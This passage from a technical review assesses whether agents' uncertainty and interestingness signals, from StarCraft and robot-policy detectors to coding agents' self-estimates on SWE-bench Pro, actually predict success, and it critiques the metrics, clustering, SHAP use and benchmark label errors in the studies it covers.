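A rise of 0.001 per step gives a score of 0.10, a rise of 0.01 gives 0.71 and a rise of 0.05 gives 0.98. The researchers chose the factor of 100 to make small changes visible, but it also makes large changes hard to tell apart. A rise of 0.5 gives almost the same score as a rise of 0.05.

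*Incongruity* compares what the agent expected with what it got:

I = (rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)) / reward range

Suppose the truck's estimate is 0.6 before a corner. It turns, receives no reward, and its estimate falls to 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the numerator is 0 + 0.27 − 0.6 = −0.33. Rewards run from −1 to +1, so we divide by a range of 2, which gives an Incongruity of about −0.17. The negative sign means the outcome was worse than expected.

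In StarCraft, mean Incongruity stayed near 0, and the researchers concluded that most situations were highly predictable. The average does not support this conclusion, because positive and negative errors cancel. If a truck is equally likely to earn +1 or −1 on its last step and its value function correctly predicts 0, the errors are +1 and −1, which average 0. An accurate value function has an average error of 0 however random the environment is. The StarCraft task was partly random, since Red sometimes received reinforcements at a random moment and capturing a building sometimes brought Blue none. The average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, would have been a better test of predictability.

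An error in the value function affects all three measures. If the agent overestimates a hopeless position, Value is high there, and Incongruity turns negative only once the estimate starts to fall.

### Confidence across different tasks

The Hopper agent had a mean Confidence of −0.8, but its mean reward was 3,415 with a standard deviation of only 105. The StarCraft agent had a mean Confidence near 0 and missed its objective in 64% of traces. Using Confidence as a competence score for both agents would wrongly rank the StarCraft agent higher.

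This does not mean that low Confidence is a sign of competence, because the two agents' numbers are not on a common scale. The agents differ in their tasks, types of action and training methods, and the toolkit uses a different formula for each. To show that the signal is inverted, a researcher would have to find that, within a single task, runs with lower Confidence turn out better. This would be hard to test on Hopper because its rewards vary by only about 3% around the mean.

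Within Hopper, Confidence does follow a pattern. For the torque at the foot joint, it peaks at about 0.3 as the robot prepares to jump. It is lowest in mid-air, when controlling the foot has little effect, as Sequeira and Gervasio point out. A designer can use this pattern to see when the choice of torque matters. But a supervisor who asked for an alert whenever Confidence was low would get one on every hop.

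### Seven clusters of StarCraft traces

To find out whether the StarCraft agent behaved differently under different conditions, the researchers grouped its traces using only the interestingness measures. Each step had 13 measures: Value, Goal Conduciveness, Incongruity, and five versions each of Confidence and Riskiness (one for each of four unit types and one average).

They first measured the distance between every pair of traces with dynamic time warping. This method matches each step of one trace to one or more steps of the other, so two traces with the same pattern at different speeds count as similar. A clustering algorithm then started with every trace in its own group and repeatedly merged the two closest groups. It measured the distance between two groups as the distance between their most dissimilar members.

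This procedure can stop at any number of groups. To choose one, the researchers used the silhouette coefficient. For each trace, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A trace with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6. The average over all traces is higher when groups are compact and far apart. Eight groups gave the best average, but one of them contained a single trace, so the researchers analysed the second-best result, with seven. They then watched replays and described each group:

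| Cluster | Main events | Value | Confidence | Goal Conduciveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Marauders attack the command centre or a side building and fail | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 1 | Marauders win SiegeTanks, then wander | −0.71 | −0.37 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Marines attack an exposed command centre, or attack a side building and die | −0.39 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Marines win SiegeTanks, then die in another attack; the tanks wander | −0.69 | −0.26 | 0.00 |
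| 4 | Marines win Banshees, which destroy the command centre | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 5 | As cluster 4, but all the Marines die (three traces) | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 6 | Marines destroy both side buildings, win SiegeTanks, then wander | −0.65 | −0.25 | 0.02 |

The change from eight groups to seven was small, and an analyst can't generalise much from a group of one trace. A supervisor might still want to see that trace if it showed a rare failure.

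The agent was about equally decisive in clusters 2 and 4, with Confidence at 0.31 and 0.36, but the outcomes differed. In cluster 4 the Banshees destroy the command centre, while cluster 2 includes many traces in which the Marines die attacking a side building. Value does separate the clusters, at −0.39 for cluster 2 and 0.04 for cluster 4. This would make sense if the value function had learned that Banshees usually bring victory.

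The comparison is limited because Cluster 2 also includes direct attacks on an exposed command centre, and the researchers don't give a success rate for each cluster, so the size of the difference in outcomes is unknown. The figures are also averages over whole traces, but a supervisor must decide before a trace begins. Much of the trace is over by the time the Banshees have arrived and raised Value.

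Confidence was more informative about SiegeTanks. It was negative in the three clusters where the agent wins tanks and then wanders (1, 3 and 6) and positive in the others. The researchers conclude that the agent had not learned what to do with tanks. The replays support this, although low Confidence alone could also mean that the orders made little difference.

The evidence for the other two measures is weaker. The researchers write that Goal Conduciveness clearly separates traces by whether the agent achieved its main or secondary objectives. But cluster 5, where the command centre falls, scores 0.13, slightly less than cluster 2 at 0.15. An agent that wanders until time runs out also adds many steps with no change in value, which pull its average toward 0. For Incongruity, the researchers write that the agent clearly over- or underestimated some situations, but the cluster means range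 only from −0.01 to 0.01.

They also infer "competency-controlling conditions", which change how well the agent does. Their examples are the type of infantry Blue starts with and the presence of Banshees. The clusters make both plausible, but a more direct test would use the same 1,000 traces to compare success rates between scenarios with Marines and with Marauders, and between scenarios with and without a Starport. The second comparison should use the Starport rather than the Banshees because the agent has to win the Banshees, so it tends to have already fought well in traces that contain them. If the success rates alone identified the same conditions, the interestingness measures would have added little to this part of the analysis.

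Another weakness of the descriptions in the table is that the researchers wrote them after the clusters had formed, and a person can find a description for almost any group of replays. A stricter test, which neither study reports, would be to give unlabelled replays to people who had not seen the clusters and ask them to assign each replay to one of the seven descriptions. If they usually chose the right one, that would suggest the descriptions capture real differences.

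### Repeated traces in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Trace lengths varied too much for the earlier method, so Sequeira and Gervasio averaged each measure over each trace and clustered the averages. Averaging discards the order of events, so a trace in which Value rises steadily can have the same average as one in which it falls steadily.

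The silhouette coefficient was best for 14 clusters, but the researchers chose five, which they considered the best balance between the number of clusters and their sizes. They don't report the coefficient for either number. This choice departs much further from the stated criterion than the choice of seven over eight. The five clusters may be easier to explain, but at least some of them combine groups that the criterion would have kept separate.

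| Cluster | Traces | Lives left | Score | Length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 451 | 3.53 ± 0.75 | 11.53 ± 13.47 | 248 ± 238 |
| 1 | 226 | 3.72 ± 0.45 | 318.42 ± 28.82 | 2,879 ± 1,131 |
| 2 | 70 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 359.00 ± 0.00 | 740 ± 0 |
| 3 | 190 | 0.33 ± 0.47 | 29.28 ± 15.23 | 332 ± 181 |
| 4 | 63 | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 37.00 ± 0.00 | 166 ± 0 |

Within cluster 2, all 70 traces have the same score, length and number of lives left. The same is true within cluster 4, which has 63 traces. Sequeira and Gervasio report that the agent followed exactly the same strategy in each trace of cluster 2 and exactly the same pattern in each trace of cluster 4. The most likely explanation is that the agent repeated the same stretch of play many times.

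If 133 of the 1,000 traces are copies of just two, the set contains at most 869 different traces. The agent's mean score was 110, but it would be about 96 if each of the two repeated traces counted once. The remaining traces may not be independent either. A trace ends whenever the agent loses a life, and a game has five lives, so several traces can come from the same game, each after the first starting with the bricks the previous one left.

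Repetition also makes the clustering look better than it is. The distance between identical traces is 0, so a cluster that contains only copies of one trace has a = 0 and a silhouette of 1, the maximum. This would happen with any measure computed from the traces, even one unrelated to competence.

Cluster 2 also had the highest mean Stochasticity of the five, although its traces all ended the same way. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the agent's actions have no effect while the ball bounces above the wall, so the agent receives different rewards in situations that look the same to it. In that case, the measure reflects what the agent cannot predict from its view of the screen, even where the game repeats exactly. A designer could find this useful, but a supervisor would be wrong to read it as randomness in the environment.

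The researchers stress that the clustering used no scores or lives. However, the clusters differed mainly in Value and Stochasticity, which both come from the agent's predictions of future reward. The score is the sum of the rewards, so it is less surprising that the clusters also differed in score.

### Explaining the measures with SHAP

Finally, the researchers looked for elements of the StarCraft task that were associated with high or low values of each measure. They described every step of the task with 529 features, such as the types of unit present, the size of each force, how groups of units were moving and what orders they had. For each of the 13 measures, they trained a model, built from many small decision trees, to predict the measure from these features. They then used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

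SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a gain among players. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the formula for the share of feature i:

φᵢ = (1 / M!) × Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ i) − v(S_R)]

Here v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, R is one of the M! orders in which the M features can become known, and S_R is the set of features known before i in that order. Feature i's share is therefore the change in the expected prediction when i becomes known, averaged over all orders.

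Suppose a model predicts a truck's Confidence from two features, rain and darkness. The prediction is 0.2 when neither is known, 0 when only rain is known, 0.1 when only darkness is known and −0.4 when both are. Adding rain changes the prediction by −0.2 if it comes first and by −0.5 if it comes second, so its share is the average, −0.35. Adding darkness changes the prediction by −0.1 if it comes first and by −0.4 if it comes second, so its share is −0.25. The two shares add up to the full change of −0.6.

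For Value, the most important features were the distance to the command centre and to the enemy in general, the health of both forces, and whether the agent was attacking the command centre. This is a reasonable check that the value function had learned something sensible, but it reveals little new, because the designers had already rewarded the agent for capturing the command centre, destroying enemy units and keeping its own.

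SHAP explains the tree model's predictions, so its results are useful only if those predictions are good. The model predicted Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity poorly, so the researchers left both out of the analysis. They suggest that predicting these two would require information from earlier steps. Leaving them out was the right decision, but the conclusions of both papers still refer to identifying the factors that affect competence along each dimension, even though the StarCraft analysis covered only three of the five.

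The models may also predict the other measures less well than their good results suggest. The researchers trained each model on a random 80% of steps and tested it on the remaining 20%, so steps from the same trace appear in both sets. For a step in the middle of a trace, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) that the model trained on at least one of the two neighbouring steps, when the game looked almost the same. Splitting the data by trace would have shown how well the models predict in games they haven't seen. The reported number of training examples, about 1.3 million, is also puzzling, because 80% of 1,000 traces with an average of 160 steps would be 128,000.

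Correlated features make the shares harder to interpret. In StarCraft, for example, the number of units and their total health rise and fall together, so a high share for one could partly reflect the other. Chen and colleagues describe two versions of the method. In one, a feature can receive credit because it is correlated with others, even if the model does not use it. When they trained a model to predict five-year mortality without body mass index, this version still gave body mass index some credit. The other version credits only features the model uses, but it may test the model on impossible combinations of features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is more critical and cautions against such explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

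### The Banshee example

The researchers also used SHAP to examine individual moments when a measure was far from its usual level. In one trace, Confidence in the orders to the Banshees was normally high but dropped suddenly at about step 85. In the replay, the Banshees had stopped attacking the command centre and turned toward the Factory, while Blue units began to attack Red Marauders. The features with the largest SHAP values reflected the same events. The researchers concluded that Confidence was low because the Banshees had been "forced" to help the ground units.

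The example shows that a drop in Confidence can direct an analyst to an unusual moment among roughly 160,000 recorded steps, but it does not establish what caused the drop. Some of the 529 features describe the agent's orders, which come from the same policy as the Confidence value, so a change in the Banshees' target and a drop in Confidence may both result from something else in the scene. The researchers could test their explanation in a simulator by restarting the trace just before step 85, moving the ground units away from the enemy and checking whether Confidence stays high.

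The researchers propose that an operator could tell the ground units not to fight when Banshees are available, or that a designer could change the reward and retrain the agent. Both remedies assume that helping the ground units was a mistake, but the researchers say only that such situations may have undesirable consequences, such as the loss of ground units. They do not report how this trace ended, so helping may have been the better choice.

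### Claims about users

In its simulated task, the StarCraft agent succeeds in about a third of random scenarios. It is less decisive in traces where it wins SiegeTanks and gives higher value estimates in traces where it wins Banshees. These findings suggest experiments a designer could try, such as giving the agent more training with tanks. Neither study tested whether the measures could forecast success in new scenarios.

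Both papers also make claims about people. The StarCraft paper concludes that the framework gives people a more complete view of an agent's competence, and its abstract refers to users making "more informed decisions". But both papers state that the researchers did not run a user study, and describe the experiments as "a necessary first step" to identify the kinds of insight the measures can provide. This more modest description fits the evidence. The researchers found patterns they considered informative, but they had designed the measures and knew the tasks well. An operator without that background might miss these patterns or draw different conclusions from them.

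In 2023, Sequeira and Gervasio narrowed the toolkit's intended audience to agent designers who are experts in reinforcement learning, and wrote that alerts for non-technical operators were still in development. They also built an interactive tool for watching replays next to plots of the measures and sorting the traces by their average on any measure. Its value to designers is untested. They had tried an earlier version of the framework with people, using the short video clips described in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), but that version did not work with agents based on neural networks.

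Papers in this field often lack a user study. Of the 238 papers directly within the field in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), only 55, or 23%, had one. Saulières argues that every method in the field should have at least one, because people use the explanations.

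## Whether uncertainty signals predict success

SRI's researchers left open whether their agents' signals could predict success. To test this, a researcher records the signal on each run, determines independently of the signal whether the run succeeded, and measures the signal's calibration and discrimination. She then repeats the test under different conditions, such as new tasks or lighting, because a signal that works on familiar tasks may fail on unfamiliar ones.

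How well a signal predicts success depends on when the researcher records it and on the mix of tasks. A signal recorded at the end of a run may only reflect a failure that has already happened. To see the effect of the task mix, suppose a truck makes equally many trips on two routes and succeeds on 90% of trips on one and 10% on the other. A signal that shows only the route has an AUROC of 0.90 over all trips but 0.5 within either route. It would help a supervisor choose a route, but not decide which trips on that route to hold back.

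### Forecasts from simulated runs

An agent can estimate its chance of success by simulating the task many times and counting the successes. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) simulated a cart that balances a pole and the robot arm that pushes a ball to a target. They trained a neural network to predict how each environment responds to actions. The network receives only the starting state. A planner chooses an action, the network predicts the next state, and these steps repeat until the task ends. Each prediction includes a random draw, so repeated simulations differ. If the ball reaches the target within 15 seconds in 83 of 100 simulations, the agent reports 83% confidence.

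This forecast combines uncertainty with a definition of success. If a truck's simulated trips take from 10 to 25 minutes and the deadline is 30, the spread is wide but the forecast is 100%. If they all take 31 or 32 minutes with the same deadline, the spread is narrow but the forecast is 0%. Someone who ranked the two trips by spread alone would wrongly rate the second as more likely to succeed.

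The researchers compared forecasts with real outcomes in the simulator, using 1,000 forecasts for each task. The new model's Brier score was 0.145 for the cart and 0.088 for the arm. A simpler network, which assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and has no memory of earlier steps, scored worse, at 0.218 and 0.199. For the arm, the new model's calibration curve was also the closest to the ideal. But these scores are hard to judge without the agent's success rate. If the arm succeeded from 90% of starting positions, a constant forecast of 90% would score 0.09, about as well as the new model.

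That model represented only aleatoric uncertainty. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, added an ensemble. Several networks first learn to forecast the whole run. A generative model then learns the remaining error, which is the difference between what happened and what a randomly chosen member of the ensemble predicted. The final forecast adds a simulated error to a member's prediction. The researchers tested this on 250 scenarios with the arm and 250 with a simulated drone, whose payload varied without the model's knowledge. They trained each model once on ample data and once on scarce data:

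| Task and training data | Ensemble with error model | 2022 model | Normal-distribution model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, ample | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Arm, scarce | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Drone, ample | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Drone, scarce | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

A forecast of 50% for every scenario would have a Brier score of 0.25. Both older models did worse than that in every row, so outperforming them is not much of an achievement. The new method did far better than 0.25 on the arm, but barely better on the drone with scarce data. The 2022 model had scored 0.119 on the arm with noisy actions in the earlier paper, where the noise and the definition of success were different, so a good score in one set-up is weak evidence of how well a method will do in another.

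Scarce training data also differs from unfamiliar conditions. Acharya and colleagues gave forecasts for unfamiliar conditions in their workshop paper, but they did not report outcomes.

### New forecasts during a task

A forecast made at the start can quickly go out of date. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, describe an algorithm that makes a new forecast whenever the agent observes something its model considered unlikely. The trigger is the Surprise Index, the total probability of all events less likely than the one observed:

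SI(e) = Σ p(x), over all x with p(x) < p(e)

Suppose a robot's model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.07 and 0.03 to seeing zero, one, two and three craters nearby. If the robot sees one crater, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10, and it keeps its forecast. If it sees two, the index is 0.03. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current position and reports a new confidence.

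The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three goals. Craters could disable the robot, and dust made its movements less predictable. The robot drove toward the goal for which confidence was highest and could switch goals after a new forecast. The researchers ran each method 100 times in each environment. When the obstacles moved after ten steps and the robot was not informed, the algorithm led to significantly more deliveries than a single forecast at the start or a random choice of goal. When the obstacles stayed in place, a single forecast did equally well. In a second experiment, confidence fell when the researchers added obstacles and rose when they removed them.

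The extra deliveries show that the forecasts ranked the goals well enough to improve the robot's choices. The researchers did not compare stated confidence with success rates, so the results do not show whether the robot succeeded 80% of the time when it forecast an 80% chance of success. The test also favoured the algorithm because the robot's model was a copy of the simulator that lacked only the new obstacles. A real robot's model would have other errors, and a trigger that monitors only craters and dust would miss a failing battery.

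### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Recent tests use vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) compares many failure predictors on the same runs. The researchers ran several VLAs on simulated and real tasks, labelled each run a success or a failure, and held out some tasks to test the predictors on new ones.

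Some predictors use only the policy's uncertainty, such as its token probabilities or the variance among ten sampled actions. Others learn from labelled past runs. One of these measures whether the policy's internal state is closer to its states in past successes or in past failures. Another, also called SAFE, is a small neural network trained to predict failure from the internal state. The table shows AUROC for two VLAs on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, of which three were held out:

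| Predictor | Uses past outcomes | OpenVLA, seen tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π0-FAST, seen tasks | π0-FAST, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | No | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Variance of sampled actions | No | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Cosine distance to past runs | Yes | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Trained detector (SAFE-LSTM) | Yes | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

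Token probabilities barely predicted whether OpenVLA would succeed. Disagreement between sampled actions predicted success better, and methods that used past outcomes predicted it best. This ranking did not hold everywhere. STAC, which checks whether a policy's successive plans agree where they overlap, scored 0.85 on new tasks with π0-FAST without any labelled failures. With the related policy π0 on the same benchmark, it scored 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

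Past outcomes help predict success on new tasks only if what is learned from them still applies. On a different simulated benchmark, one measure of distance to past runs had an AUROC of 0.88 on seen tasks and 0.53 on new ones, while a version of the trained detector fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. The distance measure can fail on new tasks because they look different from earlier ones whether or not the robot is doing them well.

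These AUROCs use the highest score from the whole run, so an alarm after the robot has dropped an object counts as much as one before. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded when each failure began. They trained their detector on the steps before that moment and counted an alarm as a success only if it came in time. On new tasks, their detector scored up to 30% higher than the strongest trained alternative on their summary measure of early detection.

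A detector also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. Researchers often set it with conformal prediction, which uses scores from past successful runs to limit how often new successful runs trigger false alarms. The guarantee assumes that the new runs resemble the past ones. Podolinsky and colleagues set their threshold to limit both false alarms and missed failures. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run of the experiment that their procedure certified. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with 0% to 21% for the alternatives.

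Some failure detectors use no examples of failure, because collecting them can be expensive or dangerous. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combine a measure of distance from the training data with a second detector. They report that the two catch different kinds of failure and that the combination often outperforms methods that need much more computation.

### Task difficulty and unfamiliar inputs

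An uncertainty signal may appear to predict success only because it shows which tasks the agent has practised. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) tested this with SmolVLA, a small VLA, on the ten LIBERO tasks. They compared nine uncertainty scores, including the disagreement between two separately trained policies, the entropy of one policy's actions and two new measures of novelty. The novelty measures range from near 0 for inputs that resemble the training demonstrations to near 1 for inputs far from all of them.

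Across the ten tasks, the better novelty measure had a rank correlation of 0.77 with success, with signs set so that higher is better. The best disagreement score reached 0.75 and action entropy reached 0.43. The researchers then tested a score based only on the number of training demonstrations for each task, and it reached 0.82. Before its extra training, the policy had no demonstrations for seven of the ten tasks and almost always failed them. It succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts at the other three. Any score that separated these two groups would have looked like a good predictor of success.

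The demonstration count is a useful baseline. The nine scores' correlations with success closely matched their correlations with the count, which suggests that the scores mostly measured practice. However, the count cannot replace an uncertainty signal, because it gives every attempt at a task the same score and is unavailable for a task nobody has labelled.

Within a task, where the count doesn't help, the signals did much worse. The researchers ran the policy three times from each of 50 starting positions per task. After ten rounds of extra training, the best novelty measure predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.61 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.66). The best-known disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.55, and entropy was near or below chance. Luck explains part of this, because about 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same starting position, and no signal recorded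 at the start could predict that variation.

Keller and colleagues then changed the inputs, for example by blacking out the wrist camera or rewording the instruction. Within-task AUROC rose to between 0.75 and 0.79 for the three scores they tested. Some of these changes were easy to detect and greatly reduced the policy's success rate, which fell from 79% in ordinary attempts to 13% with a strongly reworded instruction and 0% with the wrist camera blacked out.

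Some unfamiliar inputs were harmless, though. Mild image noise raised the wrist camera's novelty score without lowering success. Changes to the scene lowered success by about 40 percentage points, but even the best novelty measure detected them only moderately well. A supervisor who treated novelty as a measure of danger would have overestimated the risk from the noise and underestimated the risk from the changed scene.

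### Coding agents' stated chances of success

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether uncertainty signals predict success in language-model agents. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and an attempt counted as a success if it passed the benchmark's tests.

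Other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, an agent could read the code but not run or change it. During the work, an agent saw the steps so far and gave an estimate after 25%, 50% and 75% of them. After the work, one agent reviewed the patch, and another reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs. The brackets show 95% intervals where the paper gives them:

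| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
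| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Every average prediction was too high. The estimated chance of success was 70% or more for 62% of failed tasks, while it was below 30% for only 11% of successful tasks.

The evidence on discrimination is much less certain. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, most of the AUROC intervals include or touch 0.5, so the agents may have been unable to tell successes from failures at all. In all three models, AUROC was higher for estimates made before the work than for those made after an ordinary review, although the reviewer had more information. None of these differences is statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting.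 After the work, the reviewer found the patch's logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

Average estimates of success fell during the work, from 58% to 37% and then 17% for Claude, and from 67% to 63% and then 47% for GPT. Confidence fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and for Claude it fell slightly more in the successes, so the drop gave a supervisor little warning of failure. Claude's average passed the true success rate of 27% as it fell, so its calibration improved for a time even though its AUROC had dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini was a partial exception, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

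Telling the reviewer to look for bugs improved calibration in all three models, but not always for the same reason. For GPT, it lowered the average estimate by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 points on failed ones, almost the same as subtracting a constant. Recalibrating the ordinary review worked better (ECE 0.01 instead of 0.30), and neither approach improved discrimination. For Claude, the bug search lowered estimates by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, so it may have found real faults, though the difference between those two drops could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

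Kaddour and colleagues report that Barkan, Black and Sourbut also found overconfidence in every model they tested for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* Models released since early 2026 may succeed more often, which would make them less overconfident even if their stated confidence stayed the same.

### Errors in the benchmark's verdicts

These comparisons depend on the benchmark grading patches correctly. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken. A correct patch can fail a broken task, for example if the tests require something the task description doesn't mention.

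Suppose, as an illustrative bound, that 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and that each agent succeeded on all 30 but was recorded as failing. The actual success rates would then be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. The predictions after an ordinary review were 73%, 77% and 61%, so all three would still be too high.

Gemini's overconfidence would remain large, but Claude's would be only 4 points. A random sample of 100 tasks could contain more than 30 broken ones. With 35, Claude's rate could be as high as 62%, slightly above its prediction. Even under the original bound, GPT's and Claude's estimates after a search for bugs would be too low. But the bound is generous to the agents, because some patches for broken tasks were probably wrong, and faulty tests can also accept bad patches.

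Label errors affect AUROC differently. Suppose a fraction q of the recorded failures are really successes, and the agents give them the same range of estimates as the recorded successes. If the recorded successes are all correct, then:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − q) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

For GPT, 30 of the 65 recorded failures would be mislabeled, so q, the mislabeled share, is 0.46. The true AUROC would then be about 0.65 after the work, compared with the measured 0.58, and about 0.72 before the work, compared with the measured 0.62. For Gemini, the value after the work would rise only from 0.51 to 0.52. These labeling errors therefore lower the measured AUROC, but they can't explain why Gemini's is near chance after the work.

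The bias can also make the measured AUROC too high. This would happen if broken tasks have vague descriptions that make agents cautious, because the agents would give low estimates to patches that the tests wrongly reject. Wrong test results also affect recalibration, which fits the stated probabilities to the recorded outcomes. An ECE of 0.01 shows that the probabilities closely match those outcomes, including any that are wrong.

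### What past outcomes and outside checks add

A supervisor who ignored the coding agents' estimates and always used the model's past success rate would have had more accurate probabilities. A constant estimate at the actual rate has a better (lower) Brier score than the best of the agents' estimates before or after the work: 0.23 against 0.31 for GPT, 0.17 against 0.51 for Gemini and 0.20 against 0.26 for Claude. These constant estimates use hindsight, but a rate from a similar set of earlier tasks should be close. However, a constant estimate can't help her choose between tasks, because it is the same for all of them.

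Someone choosing between individual situations could use the result of an earlier attempt at the same one. Keller and colleagues compared this with uncertainty signals as a way to decide which attempts to hand to a stronger policy. On their scale, choosing at random scores 0 and choosing with perfect hindsight scores 1. In ordinary conditions, a single earlier trial of both policies scored 0.27 within tasks, while the best signal scored 0.11. When the researchers changed the inputs, the signals scored between 0.40 and 0.46, and the single trial scored only 0.21. One trial is noisy evidence, and the signals could detect some of the changes that caused failures. But the stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of change, so the signals' advantage may not extend to other causes of failure.

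An agent can also combine familiarity with past outcomes. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) describes a robot that searches a building for people. It compares each camera image with places it has already seen. If nothing is similar enough, it asks a person whether it is doing well there and stores the answer. Otherwise, it uses the answer stored for the most similar place. In a demonstration on recorded images, the person judged the robot competent in corridors but not in a lab, where furniture hid people from view. On a second pass, the robot rated itself competent only in the corridors, a distinction it could not have made from familiarity alone because both places were equally familiar. The paper gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

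Another language model is a weaker outside check than it may seem. Before the coding work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Kaddour and colleagues also asked GPT to review 25 of Gemini's patches, and its AUROC was 0.39, compared with 0.55 when it reviewed its own. The sample is too small to show that outside review is worse, but the result does not suggest that outside review is better. The reviewing agents could not run tests, which would have provided evidence independent of any model's judgement.

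On its own, an uncertainty signal can identify tasks that an agent has hardly practised and some harmful changes to its inputs. It poorly predicts which attempts at a familiar task will fail, and no one can read it as a reliable probability without a record of outcomes.

In the delivery game, better discrimination would raise the supervisor's score. Suppose 35% of trips would succeed, so a supervisor with no signal declines all 100 and scores −25. Suppose also that the signal is perfectly calibrated, and that before calibration its scores for successes and failures follow normal distributions with equal spread. With an AUROC of 0.62, GPT's figure before the work, she would score about −19. With 0.78, the trained robot detector's best average on new tasks, she would score about −8. With perfect discrimination, she would score +18.75.

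## What can be established without participants

The delivery-game scores of −19 and −8 assume an ideal supervisor, who reads the signal correctly and always acts on it. A computer can calculate these scores, but it can't show that a real supervisor would earn them. The argument that a signal or explanation helps people involves six claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Participants needed |
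|---|---|---|
| The calculation is correct | The program gives the right answer on cases worked out by hand | No |
| The explanation is faithful to the agent | It matches exact values, or changes when the agent's behaviour changes | No |
| It is stable | It stays similar after changes that should not matter | No |
| It carries information about the outcome | It predicts success on new runs | No |
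| A person can extract that information | People who see it judge the chance of success more accurately | Yes |
| The person decides better | People who see it earn more than people who don't | Yes |

Researchers can test the claims about the calculation, the agent and the outcome by computer, but they need participants to find out what a person infers from a signal and what she then decides.

Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the next. For example, a program can calculate the Stochasticity score correctly even though the score isn't a reliable measure of unpredictability. A signal can also be informative without being faithful. A weather forecast, for instance, may predict the truck's success without describing anything inside the truck.

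### Comparing explanations with exact answers

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the agent behaves. This is hard to test because the right explanation is usually unknown. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using games small enough for a computer to calculate the right answer.

One method uses Shapley values to estimate which squares of a board make an agent more or less certain about its return. This requires the agent's prediction for every combination of visible and hidden squares, but an ordinary agent hasn't been trained on boards with hidden squares. Researchers commonly train a second network to imitate the agent on such boards. The explanation then describes the second network rather than the agent, much as SHAP described separate tree models in the StarCraft II study.

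EXPOSURE instead trains one network both to play and to explain. During training, the program hides random squares. One part of the network turns the visible squares into a belief about the whole board, another predicts the mean and variance of the return from that belief, and a third fills in the hidden squares. When the agent plays, it uses everything it can observe.

If G is the return and Q is the expected return given the full observation, the law of total variance applies again, with hidden squares in place of disagreeing models:

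Var(G | visible) = Var(Q | visible) + E[Var(G | full observation) | visible]

The paper calls the first term observational uncertainty because it comes from the hidden squares. The second is inherent uncertainty, which remains when nothing is hidden.

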